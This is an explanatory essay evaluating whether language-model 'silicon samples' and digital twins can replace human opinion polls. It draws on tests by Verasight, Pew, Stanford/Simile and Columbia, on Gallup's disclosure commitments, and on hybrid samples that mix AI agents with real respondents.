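Verasight calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario" for simulation. A model's training data includes the results of many earlier elections, often down to the county, along with extensive analysis of who voted for whom. Voters usually choose between two parties, and most stick with their own. Suppose 90% of voters identify with a party and 95% of those vote for it. A rule that assigns these voters to their party and guesses at random for the rest would get (0.90 × 95%) + (0.10 × 50%), or about 90%, of all votes right. Verasight reports that the silicon samples of Argyle and colleagues, whose backstories included party, also matched 90% of people's actual votes. Those elections had already taken place, so the results could have been in the model's training data.

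Elections are in one respect a hard test. The forecaster has to predict who will vote, and in a close race an error of 2 points can mean picking the wrong winner, while the same error would hardly matter in a poll about parking fees. A simulation that misses a close election might therefore still estimate opinion on a familiar issue reasonably well.

A model is much less likely to predict opinion accurately on a new issue than on a familiar one. Suppose a state proposes to replace its gasoline tax with a charge for every mile driven. No earlier vote shows how people divide on the idea, so a model can only extrapolate from issues that seem similar. Party may be a poor guide, since the charge could cost a rural Republican and a suburban Democrat about the same. Many residents will have no opinion until someone explains the plan, and their opinion will then depend heavily on the explanation.

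Voters can disagree with their party even on familiar issues. Natalie Jackson of GQR pointed out to Silver Bulletin that some people in Arizona and Nevada voted in 2024 both for Trump and for expanding abortion rights. A model that relied on party would have predicted their presidential vote correctly but got their view on abortion wrong. In Verasight's test, the simulation generally got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size, and it was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Party and past votes are least useful for predicting these people's views, and many more voters may be equally hard to predict on a new policy.

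## Pew's 2026 trial and other tests against human surveys

Most of what pollsters ask about never comes to a vote, so researchers have to test simulations on those subjects against the answers of real people. Pew Research Center did this in 2026 with digital twins. Smith and five colleagues (2026) published the results on 30 September in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*. They asked whether twins with detailed profiles could reproduce the findings of high-quality opinion polls, and concluded "not really".

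The twins estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, Smith (2026) writes that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Human polls are also less accurate for subgroups, because each subgroup has fewer respondents than the full sample. A researcher can create as many synthetic Republicans as the budget allows, so the twins' errors cannot come from having too few of them. The model must misrepresent what Republicans think, or how much they disagree with one another.

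Pew's results give some reason to doubt the subgroup figures in the maternal health simulation. Heartland Forward reported a gap of about 22 points between the shares of Black and white simulated respondents who were extremely concerned. If Aaru's system exaggerates differences as Pew's twins did, the real gap is smaller. The claim of bipartisan support also depends on the simulated answers of Republicans, whom Pew's twins imitated badly. Aaru builds its agents differently, so Pew's results don't prove its figures wrong.

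The Pew researchers also examined timely questions, the certainty and factual knowledge of the synthetic respondents, and the choice of AI model, which itself changed the results. Factual knowledge is an unusual problem for a simulation because a pollster who asks which party controls the Senate wants to find out how many people don't know, and the model can usually answer correctly. It has to give wrong answers as often as the public does, and for the kinds of people who would give them. *Synthetic respondents*, a table of research on the method, lists a 2022 study by Aher and colleagues in which models reproduced the findings of several classic experiments but were more accurate than real participants.

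Two days before Pew published the trial, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the center does not use AI to create or model public opinion, and that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys". A good result for the twins would have been awkward for Pew, whose reputation depends on interviewing people. But Pew published its prompts and the full list of variables in the twins' profiles, so critics who suspect the test was unfair can rerun it.

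### Verasight's tests

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has measured several of these problems. In its main report, from June 2026, Morris and colleagues give the wording and error for every question and the complete prompt for one agent.

In a simple first version in 2025, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents and had it predict each person's answers to three questions. Its estimate of Trump's approval was about 4 points off, even though it wrongly predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved would approve. On whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes, it put the wrong side ahead and almost never answered "don't know". Morris and Leff (2026) write in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that errors for subgroups in this first study averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the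 smallest groups.

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* added each person's voting history from official records, a question about Trump's tariffs, step-by-step reasoning and a newer model, GPT-5. The estimate of the congressional vote improved, but the estimate of Trump's approval got worse.

Simulations did even worse on questions outside politics. In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions and put them to 2,000 adults. Its *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that across 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology, the simulated answers had a mean absolute error of 14.5 points, which is the average gap between the simulated and human percentages over all the answer options. If 40% of people say yes, 50% say no and 10% don't know, and a simulation returns 46%, 52% and 2%, the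 gaps are 6, 2 and 8 points and the average is 5.3. Verasight's main analysis excluded questions that allowed several answers, because the model did so badly on them.

For the June report, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best system they could. They called it THESEUS, and it works in five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from public census records, with their age, sex, race, education, income and location.
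2. Add facts about each one's local area, such as its median income and its vote in the 2020 presidential election.
3. Fit statistical models to about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews, and use them to give each agent a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of its own finances and a main source of news.
4. Have GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, estimate how likely each agent is to choose each answer to 16 questions.
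5. Weight the results as in an ordinary survey.

The average error over the 16 questions was 6.6 points, but it varied widely from one question to another:

| Subject of the question | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress (the "generic ballot") | 1.8 points |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 |
| Military operation in Iran as a use of taxpayers' money | 4.6 |
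| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Voting for a candidate from a new party | 10.1 |
| Trade-off between tax cuts and social spending | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

A second poll of real people would also differ from the first. With 1,000 respondents and evenly divided opinion, the chance error has a standard deviation of 1.58 points and an average size of about 0.8 times that, or 1.3 points. THESEUS was therefore nearly as accurate as a fresh poll on the generic ballot and Trump's approval, but its error on Venezuela was about ten times as large as a fresh poll's.

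Party accounts for much of the difference. Morris and colleagues found that party, ideology and past vote capture more than 95% of the variation in presidential approval and the generic ballot. They are much less useful for predicting how closely someone has followed a military strike, and this strike happened after GPT-5.4 was trained. Pollsters also regularly ask the questions that THESEUS answered well, so a customer could get the same figures free from the latest polling averages.

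The test favored the simulation in one respect, because the same interviews supplied both the agents' politics and the real results used for comparison. Any peculiarity of Verasight's panel would therefore appear in both. Those 15,000 interviews would cost about $65,000 to $70,000, so a newcomer who wanted to copy THESEUS would first have to pay for a good deal of human polling.

Morris and colleagues then tried to reduce the error. Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 barely changed it (6.7 points compared with 6.8), because extra agents repeat the model's mistakes. Combining a GPT model with a Claude model left it about the same, which suggests that models from different companies make similar errors. Giving the agents current news, which Schneier and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for the mistake over Ukraine, made most answers worse. The news came with an estimate of national opinion,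 and the model moved every agent toward that estimate, so agents that should have disagreed began to give similar answers.

### How the choice of settings can steer a result

Verasight's figures illustrate Jamie Cummins's finding that a few decisions can greatly change how well a silicon sample matches human data. In the first study, the errors on Trump's approval and the generic ballot ranged from 4 to 23 points across models, according to a passage that FlowingData quotes. Verasight found that o3 and GPT-5 did worse than the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a firm cannot avoid the problem by always using the latest model. Wording also had an effect. When Morris and colleagues had THESEUS reason through each agent's politics and background before answering, its average error fell from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

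The share of undecided answers partly reflects what Morris and colleagues expected, because they gave the model ranges for "don't know" answers, such as 2 to 5% for presidential approval and 18 to 35% for obscure policies. They also named four topics (DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third parties and deportation) as ones many Americans had never considered. Four of the five worst questions were on those topics. The questions may have been hard, or the instruction may have made too many agents undecided.

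An optional step goes further. The model first researches a question and estimates the national result without using any agents. The researchers then shift every agent's answer until the total is halfway between the agents' own result and that estimate. They do this by adding the same amount, c, to each agent's log-odds:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + c

Here p is an agent's original probability of saying yes and p′ is the new one. If c is 0.2, an agent at 40% moves to 45%, while one at 90% moves only to 92%, so firm opinions change less than uncertain ones. The step improved accuracy, especially on recent events. But someone had to choose to move the total halfway rather than a quarter or three quarters of the way.

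This freedom is useful to anyone who wants a particular answer. Suppose a client hopes to announce majority support for a bill. With five models, four sets of traits, four ways to word the persona and three ways to turn replies into numbers, a firm can run 240 versions of the same poll. If the results range from 44% to 56%, the firm can publish a majority without inventing anything. A conventional pollster can choose between weightings, as Nate Cohn's experiment in Florida showed, but every weighting starts from the same interviews, and trying a different questionnaire means paying for new ones.

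The same freedom makes a record of past successes less convincing. Suppose each version has a 30% chance of coming close to any known result, and a firm advertises a system that came close three times out of three. One version chosen in advance would do that by luck with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the 240 versions succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one of them got all three right would be:

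1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁴⁰ = 99.9%

Real versions share many errors, so the true figure is lower. But a buyer who sees only the winning version cannot tell whether it is accurate or beat the many others by chance.

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr surveyed people about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets alongside, using ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model Qwen. They compared three methods, including producing all the respondents from a single prompt and first creating a varied set of personas and then expanding it. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarizes their finding that silicon samples can become surprisingly good at reproducing their own results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's.

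### Exaggerated gaps and missing disagreement

Pew's finding that twins exaggerate the differences between groups seems to conflict with studies that find too little variation in simulated answers. But survey answers vary in two ways, because people within a group disagree with one another and the groups have different averages. The two parts add up exactly:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

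Suppose a population is half Republican and half Democratic, and 80% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats support a measure. The table compares this population with two invented simulations. Overall support is 50% in all three.

| | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Variance within parties | Variance between parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
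| Simulation with an exaggerated gap | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Simulation with a compressed gap | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

On a yes-or-no question, the total variance depends only on the topline. If the topline stays the same and the gap between the parties widens, disagreement within them must shrink. One researcher could therefore correctly report that the exaggerated simulation has too much difference between groups, while another correctly reports that it has too little variation among Republicans. Pew's two patterns are related in the same way, since there is little disagreement within a group when nearly every member gives the same answer.

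This can happen when the model always returns the most likely answer for each person's group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would say yes, the model's answers will be yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, which turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. Asking the model for probabilities, as Verasight did, avoids this particular mistake.

On a scale with many points, the total variance can shrink as well. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, had ChatGPT play respondents from the American National Election Studies and rate groups on a "feeling thermometer", where a higher number means warmer feelings. The average ratings were very similar to the real respondents', but the ratings varied far less. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. Missing variance can make a finding look stronger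 than it is. If men and women differ by 5 degrees on average and ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the difference is a fifth of a standard deviation. If a simulation keeps the 5-degree difference but halves the standard deviation, the difference becomes two fifths of a standard deviation.

This resolves only part of the conflict, because some simulations make the gaps between groups too small. THESEUS understated the gap between Republicans and Democrats, with estimates for both parties too close to an even split. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, well above the 6.6 for the whole sample. Errors like these can cancel out in the overall result, as in the table, where the compressed simulation is 20 points off for each party but exactly right for the country. Verasight's Senate test showed the same compression, but its simulated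 differences between groups still correlated fairly strongly (0.79) with those in CNN's voter poll.

Part of the compression in THESEUS may come from how its agents were built. Separate statistical models assigned each agent's party, ideology and 2024 vote, so some agents may have received combinations that are rare among real people, such as a Republican who voted for Kamala Harris. Enough of these agents would pull the average Republican toward the middle, regardless of the language model's output. A twin that copies one real person's profile keeps that person's combination of traits, which could help explain why Pew found the opposite error.

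In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven subjects from crime to technology use. The models understated the differences between groups on some subjects and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. A firm therefore cannot correct its results by widening or narrowing every gap by a fixed amount.

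Ratto also found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. A calculation shows how large an error this implies. Take two groups of equal size whose true averages differ by g, and a simulation that has the right topline but a gap of g′. The errors for each group are then:

simulation: |g′ − g| / 2

same average for both groups: g / 2

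The simulation does worse than assuming the survey's average for both groups only if its gap between them is more than twice the real one or runs in the wrong direction. If the groups stand at 45% and 55%, for instance, a simulation that returns 35% and 65% is 10 points wrong about each, while assuming 50% for both is only 5 points wrong. The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage because a simulation can also get the overall average wrong, whereas the survey's average is correct by definition. Someone with no survey would not have that average.

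Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, the simulated answers showed none of the real differences between groups in access to services. A health department that used such a simulation to decide where to open a clinic might conclude that poor residents could see a doctor as easily as everyone else. Interviewing residents could correct that mistake, because they know whether a doctor was available.

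Twins are even worse at imitating individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, reports 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and those of its human original was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences between people. Gupta's *Science News* article, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026), also reported that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they imitate.

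Twins can match individual people poorly and still get the totals right. If someone shuffled a real survey's answers at random among its respondents, the correlation between each person's old and new answers would be about zero, but the totals would stay the same. The shuffling would, however, erase the differences between young and old or rich and poor. A firm that sells twins as a way to learn about particular kinds of people needs to get those differences right as well as the totals.

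### The industry's reply

Companies that sell simulations reply that their systems use better data than the ones researchers have tested. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* argues that accuracy comes from the observed behavior behind each synthetic respondent rather than from AI in general. The company claims an average error of 3.3 points against published results from Pew, Gallup and the audience-measurement firm Nielsen, compared with 5 to 6 points for opt-in panels. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) reports that its digital twins came within 0.7 points of both candidates' shares of the 2024 popular vote.

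The 2024 result had been public for more than a year when StatSocial published that figure, so anyone could have matched the result by looking it up. The survey results have a similar weakness, because Pew and Gallup publish their findings widely and a model may have learned them in training.

In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and had people and models rate the new versions. The models' ratings became significantly less like people's, though the size of the change varied by model. They advise researchers to check for each experiment whether the models' answers match people's. For a simulated poll, this would mean asking people the same question, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

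*Synthetic customers earn their stripes*, from the consulting firm Bain & Company, gives a better example. Bain built twins of a technology company's customers from their earlier answers, then gave the twins a conjoint study that the customers had already taken. In a conjoint study, people choose between products with different features so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters to them. Bain kept the customers' answers to this study out of the twins' data and reports that the twins reproduced about 90% of the key outcomes. The result is plausible, since a company's own records contain information that a model could not get elsewhere. But it comes from one client, and Bain decided which outcomes were key.

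Bain's success was also on a task that may suit simulations. *Synthetic respondents* lists a study in which synthetic consumers ranked personal care products about 90% as reliably as people do when they repeat the same test, but their answers varied too little to measure absolute levels. A ranking is enough to choose which of three shampoos to sell, but a newspaper reporting 52% support for a law needs an accurate percentage, because an error of 5 points could turn a majority into a minority.

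Pew, Verasight and academic researchers got poor results, but none of them tested every system on sale, so a much better private system could exist. Verasight gave its agents private survey data and still found large errors on unfamiliar questions. Morris and colleagues say that a company might do better by training a model further on surveys in its own field, but that for a new event it would first have to conduct the surveys the simulation was meant to replace.

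A convincing test would use questions whose answers nobody has yet. An outside body could write 30 of them, some about familiar politics and some about new proposals, and require each firm to submit its settings, toplines and subgroup figures before any interviews began. It would then survey a random sample and publish every result. It should also compare the simulations with cheap alternatives, such as an MRP estimate from older surveys. If one system's advantage over an opt-in panel had a standard deviation of 4 points across questions, the average over 30 questions would have a standard error of 4 / √30, or about 0.7 points, so the test could clearly detect a real advantage of 2 points, roughly what StatSocial claims.

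Verasight has begun a similar test of its own system. Besides the Senate races, it simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before the survey's results came out.

### If the errors shrank

If a firm's errors in such a trial were no larger than chance would produce, on every kind of question and for every group, its figures would no longer mislead people about what the public thinks. Weatherby and Recht's claim about meaning would still stand, because it does not depend on the size of the errors.

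In October, Recht contrasted a candidate's vote total, which officials can count, with the share of voters who would back the candidate today, which is much less definite. Most opinions are never officially counted, so the trial would show only that the simulation can predict the results of a survey of people. Morris and colleagues likewise call synthetic samples predictions rather than measurements of public opinion. A firm with an accurate simulation could therefore honestly write, "We expect a poll of adults to show 52% support, give or take 3 points."

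## Simile, Gallup and simulated people built from interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built one agent, or simulated person, from each transcript. Joon Sung Park and two of the other researchers later founded Simile, which sells simulations of this kind and works with Gallup. The interview method is harder for Weatherby and Recht to dismiss than an ordinary silicon sample, because each agent draws on what a real person said, while most persona prompts describe a type of person.

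The Stanford study, which the researchers carried out in the summer of 2024, went as follows:

1. A recruitment firm found participants through an opt-in online panel, using quotas for age, race, region, education and other traits.
2. An AI interviewer talked with each participant by voice. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, beginning with "tell me the story of your life", and made up its own follow-up questions. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.
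3. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test, five economic games and five experiments. They did all of this again two weeks later.
4. For each question, the researchers gave a language model the participant's whole transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

### What the 85% means

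The agents picked the same answer as the person they simulated on 68.85% of the General Social Survey questions. Two weeks later, the humans repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get 0.85, which they report as a normalized accuracy of 85%.

Suppose a participant answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them when asked again. If the agent matches 68 of the original answers, its normalized accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85%, although it got 32 answers wrong. Random guessing would match about 27 and score roughly 33%. Agents given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, so the interview added about 14 points.

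Dividing by a person's own consistency is reasonable, because nobody can fully predict a person who gives different answers to the same question. But an agent can score 100% or more without being a perfect copy. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time and no 20% of the time. Two of this person's answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). An agent that always says yes will match the person 80% of the time and score 0.80 / 0.68, or 118%.

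Agents can score well on individuals and still produce a bad poll. If 70% of people support a measure and every agent says yes, the agents match 70% of the people, about the same rate as in the Stanford study. But the poll would show 100% support, which is 30 points too high. A pollster needs to know how far off the totals were, and the 85% figure doesn't measure that.

### The funhouse mirrors

*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study, found a correlation of only 0.20 between digital twins and the people they simulated. Its final version appeared in September. The researchers started with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. Some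 of the material was unpublished, so the model could not have learned those results in training.

They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the human's, as a share of the scale. If the human answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. They then compared the twins with simulations that knew less:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
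|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic traits | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random guessing, without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The twins' 75% accuracy is what someone would get by always picking the midpoint of a scale, if people's answers were spread evenly along it. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, compare it with the 81.7% that the same panel scored when it answered a different set of questions twice. The twins' accuracy is about 92% of that figure, but random guessing reaches 77% of it.

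The 500 answers helped more with telling people apart. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might rate both at 3, while full twins might rate them at 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control.

Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. They calculated a correlation for each person across many questions, while Peng and colleagues calculated one for each question across many people. If nearly everyone rates honesty at 7 and paying taxes at 2, a model that returns 7 and 2 for everybody will correlate well with each person's answers but won't show how people differ. A campaign that wants to know who would support a policy needs the correlation across people.

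The simulated averages were also poor, differing from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues equate that with the error from surveying roughly ten randomly chosen people.

They identified five distortions in the twins' answers:

1. The twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
2. They fall back on stereotypes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model that knew only the person's demographic traits than to the person's own. The news release on Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering as an average "woman" rather than an individual woman.
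3. They imitate some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
4. They have leanings of their own. The twins trusted other people more than their humans did, and were more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants.
5. They are too rational and know too much, often answering factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes.

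The correlations were also lower on political questions, which matters for opinion polling. But a conventional statistical model needed about 180 participants' answers to the question under study to predict differences between people as well as the twins did without any. Even with answers from 650 participants, the conventional model's correlation stayed below 0.29, so the twins' low correlations partly reflect how hard people are to predict.

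### What interviews improve

Park and colleagues have since revised their paper, partly in response to findings like these. They replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and added a version that combines each interview with the person's other survey answers. Its results fall between those of a simulation based on demographics and those of real people:

| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
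|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the person's answers | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| Spread of answers (people = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects (people = 1) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The agents in the middle column agreed more with the people they simulated than with a generic simulation (73% to 64%), the opposite of the first Columbia distortion. This is good evidence that rich data about a person can make a simulation more than a stereotype with added detail. The researchers have a stake in the result, because Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile and Robb Willer owns shares in it, but they disclose this and make their code public.

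The agents are less likely than real people to mix liberal and conservative views, so a poll of agents would probably make the public look more ideologically sorted than it is. The inflated experimental effects could also mislead a researcher who used agents to plan a study. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so if the simulated effect is 4.9 times too large, the researcher will recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required, say 50 instead of 1,200.

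Interviews did not help predict choices in the economic games, in which participants decided how to divide or invest real money. No version of the agents predicted a person's choices better than the average choice of all participants did. People's accounts of themselves may predict their answers to questions better than their behavior.

### What Simile sells and what Gallup promises

Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding*, February 12, 2026). In its announcement, *The Simulation Company*, Simile describes its product as "the first AI simulation of society, populated by agents based on real humans", and says companies use it to rehearse earnings calls, model litigation outcomes and test policy changes. Index Ventures, which led the February round, reports in *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) that Simile raised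 another $200 million in July. Simile's mission, as quoted in Daily Research News Online's *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026), is to simulate "all eight billion people on earth, accurately and honestly".

Weatherby and Recht seem to have had Simile in mind, among other companies. Tangermann reports that they mention hundreds of millions of dollars in funding for Aaru and companies like it, and partnerships with Stanford and Gallup. Tangermann doesn't name Simile, nor does Recht in his April post, and the available accounts of the essay don't show whether it distinguishes between agents built from interviews and agents built from demographic profiles.

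In a 2026 podcast, Latent Space's *Simulation*, Park describes Simile's service. A client names a population, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile recruits and pays consenting people who fit, then builds models of them from interviews and other data. The client can then put survey questions or product tests to the models. Simile also runs experiments with real stakes, such as an online shop that delivers what participants choose, because Park thinks that text from the web contains too much of what people say and too little of what they do. These experiments are a sensible response to the weak results on the economic games.

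Gallup supplies randomly recruited people. From fall 2025, about 1,000 members of its standing panel gave in-depth interviews, and Gallup used these and the members' survey answers to create agents. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Gallup researchers Marlar and Ritter set out what the company will and won't do with simulated responses. It will not use them in its published estimates of public opinion or in place of interviews in its tracking surveys. When it publishes findings, it will state whether they come from people or from a simulation. The researchers write that "the two are not interchangeable", and Gallup will never describe simulated results in language that implies it measured people directly.

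That commitment is much stronger than the note at the end of Heartland Forward's summary, and it meets the essay's objection to presenting simulated opinion as real. Marlar and Ritter also acknowledge that the technology could erode public trust, which is the harm Weatherby and Recht predict.

The commercial descriptions are less careful. On its website, Simile invited customers to join a waitlist for a platform "anchored in" Gallup's panel and called it "empirically validated". The validation Marlar and Ritter describe has only begun. They report that simulated results for the general population were close enough to people's answers to justify further research, particularly on subjects the interviews had covered, but they give no error figures. Index Ventures lists Gallup among the customers using Simile's product "in production, at scale". Gallup calls its testing independent, and the testing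 may well be rigorous, but as a partner and customer, Gallup has some interest in a good result.

Marlar and Ritter suggest using agents to refine questions before people see them, which needs little accuracy, and to model hard-to-reach groups, which needs a lot. The Stanford sample would make the second use difficult, because only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%. About 24 people had to represent all Americans without a diploma, and running their agents many times would not add people to the sample. Interview-based agents also inherit nonresponse bias, since people who will talk to a machine for two hours may differ from people who won't.

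Gizmodo reports that the pharmacy chain CVS was about to expand its roster of simulated people to 100,000. If a firm made that many from interviews with 1,000 randomly chosen people, the margin of error would still be about 3 points, and the simulation would add its own errors.

### Is the answer still the person's opinion?

Ben Warner of Electric Twin describes the task in *AI polls are fake polls*. A firm has a large amount of data on, say, 5,000 people and wants to predict "how they would respond to another question". Weatherby and Recht's complaint that a silicon sample contains no actual humans does not quite fit this case, since the data come from real people, though those people have not answered the new question.

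An agent can reach its answer in different ways. Suppose a tenant describes her life in an interview, and a client later asks her agent about a cap on rent increases. If she told the interviewer that the city should limit rents, the agent only has to find the remark, and its answer fairly reports her opinion on that day. If she said only that a rent increase had forced her to move, the agent can infer, as a friend might, that she would probably support a cap. If she never mentioned housing, the agent has to rely on what the model has learned about people like her.

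Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. So for at least half of the questions, the transcript offered little evidence. All three kinds of answer look the same in the results. A firm could present its figures more honestly by reporting how many agents found the answer in an interview, how many inferred it and how many had little evidence.

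Although MRP also assigns opinions to people who never gave them, as a defender could point out, it extrapolates from people who answered the question itself. An interview-based simulation starts from answers to other questions. If the rent law contains an unpopular detail that nobody foresaw, the agents' reactions to it can only reflect the model's predictions.

The essay's claim about meaning therefore holds for new questions, but it is weaker here than for personas drawn from census tables. "Of 1,000 people we interviewed, we predict that 520 would support the cap" is still a prediction, but it is about actual people, and someone can check it by calling them back. FiftyPlusOne, which cited Simile's funding when it decided to exclude synthetic polls, concedes that simulation may become very accurate, perhaps soon, but would still not count the results as polls.

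### Old interviews, consent and wrong answers

An agent built from an interview transcript can become outdated if the person later changes their mind. Suppose 52% of the interviewees support the rent cap. Over the next year, 10% of the supporters turn against it and 2% of the opponents come to support it. Support falls to (0.90 × 52) + (0.02 × 48), or about 48%, but a poll of the agents would still show a majority. Gallup's first interviews were about a year old by the November 2026 midterms. Marlar and Ritter plan to measure how quickly the agents' predictions get worse.

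The surest remedy is to interview people again. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, while Pew pays an average of $11 for one survey. For $60 a person, a pollster could ask the same people five sets of new questions and get real answers. Shorter interviews would narrow the gap in cost. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Interviews suit a client with many questions on a stable subject better than a newspaper that wants to know what people think this week.

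The Stanford researchers spent more than six months on the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that the models would try to simulate their behavior or survey answers, that only academics would use the data, and that later models might be able to infer more from it. For 25 years, participants can ask the researchers to remove their data. The researchers state that nobody has used the interviews or the resulting agents commercially. Simile therefore has to build its products from other interviews, and the 85% doesn't directly establish how accurate those products are.

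Members of Gallup's panel also take part voluntarily, and Gallup describes their rewards as thanks for "voluntarily sharing your opinions". Marlar and Ritter do not say what the 1,000 interviewees agreed to about the use of agents. Even with full disclosure, agreeing to be simulated differs from agreeing to a survey. Survey respondents can skip a question about abortion or hang up when they learn who is asking, but an interviewee cannot refuse a question that a client puts to their agent two years later. This is an advantage for the client, and a CVS executive quoted by Gizmodo likes having no limit on questions because "there's no fatigue".

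Wrong answers may cancel out in a total, but each one is still a false statement about what a real person thinks. Park and colleagues limit this risk by giving outside researchers open access only to combined results and reviewing requests for individual ones. The risk is greater in a workplace. Simile advertises simulations of employees as well as customers, and an employer who simulated a small department might guess whose agent had opposed a new schedule. The employee, who had never seen the answer, would not know to correct it.

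A pollster who misreports an interview can go back to the recording. When an agent gives a wrong answer, it is harder to tell who is responsible, because the model's developer, the simulation company and the client who wrote the question may each have contributed to the error. Marlar and Ritter promise to disclose the method's limitations but describe no way for panel members to see or dispute what their agents answer. Gallup already knows how to reach them, so it could cheaply show a random sample of interviewees their agents' answers each year, ask which ones were wrong, and publish the percentage.

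## The Public Sentiment Institute's mixed sample and other combined uses

Gallup has promised to keep simulated answers out of its published estimates of public opinion. The Public Sentiment Institute, a polling organization, included them in March 2026, when it added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 real people. A sample that combines real and synthetic respondents is called a hybrid sample. FiftyPlusOne, which leaves such polls out of its averages, wrote about this one alongside the maternal health simulation.

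The agents made up 23% of the combined sample of 487. Suppose that 48% of the people supported a measure and 60% of the agents did. The pooled result is:

(373 × 48 + 114 × 60) / 487 = 50.8%

An answer given by a minority of the people interviewed has become the majority answer in the mixed sample. The margin of error also appears to shrink, because the usual formula gives 5.1 points for 373 respondents and 4.4 for 487. The additional 114 are AI agents, but a reader would assume they were people. Adding more agents makes the problem worse. With 1,119 agents, three for every person interviewed, the result would be 57% with a margin of 2.5 points.

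Even Ben Warner, whose company Electric Twin sells simulated audiences, does not consider this a particularly defensible way to enlarge a sample.

The agents might still deserve some weight. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure a simulation by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. They tested sixteen language models on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. Each model was worth between 7 and 49 people on these questions, and between 6 and 23 on 961 questions from older surveys.

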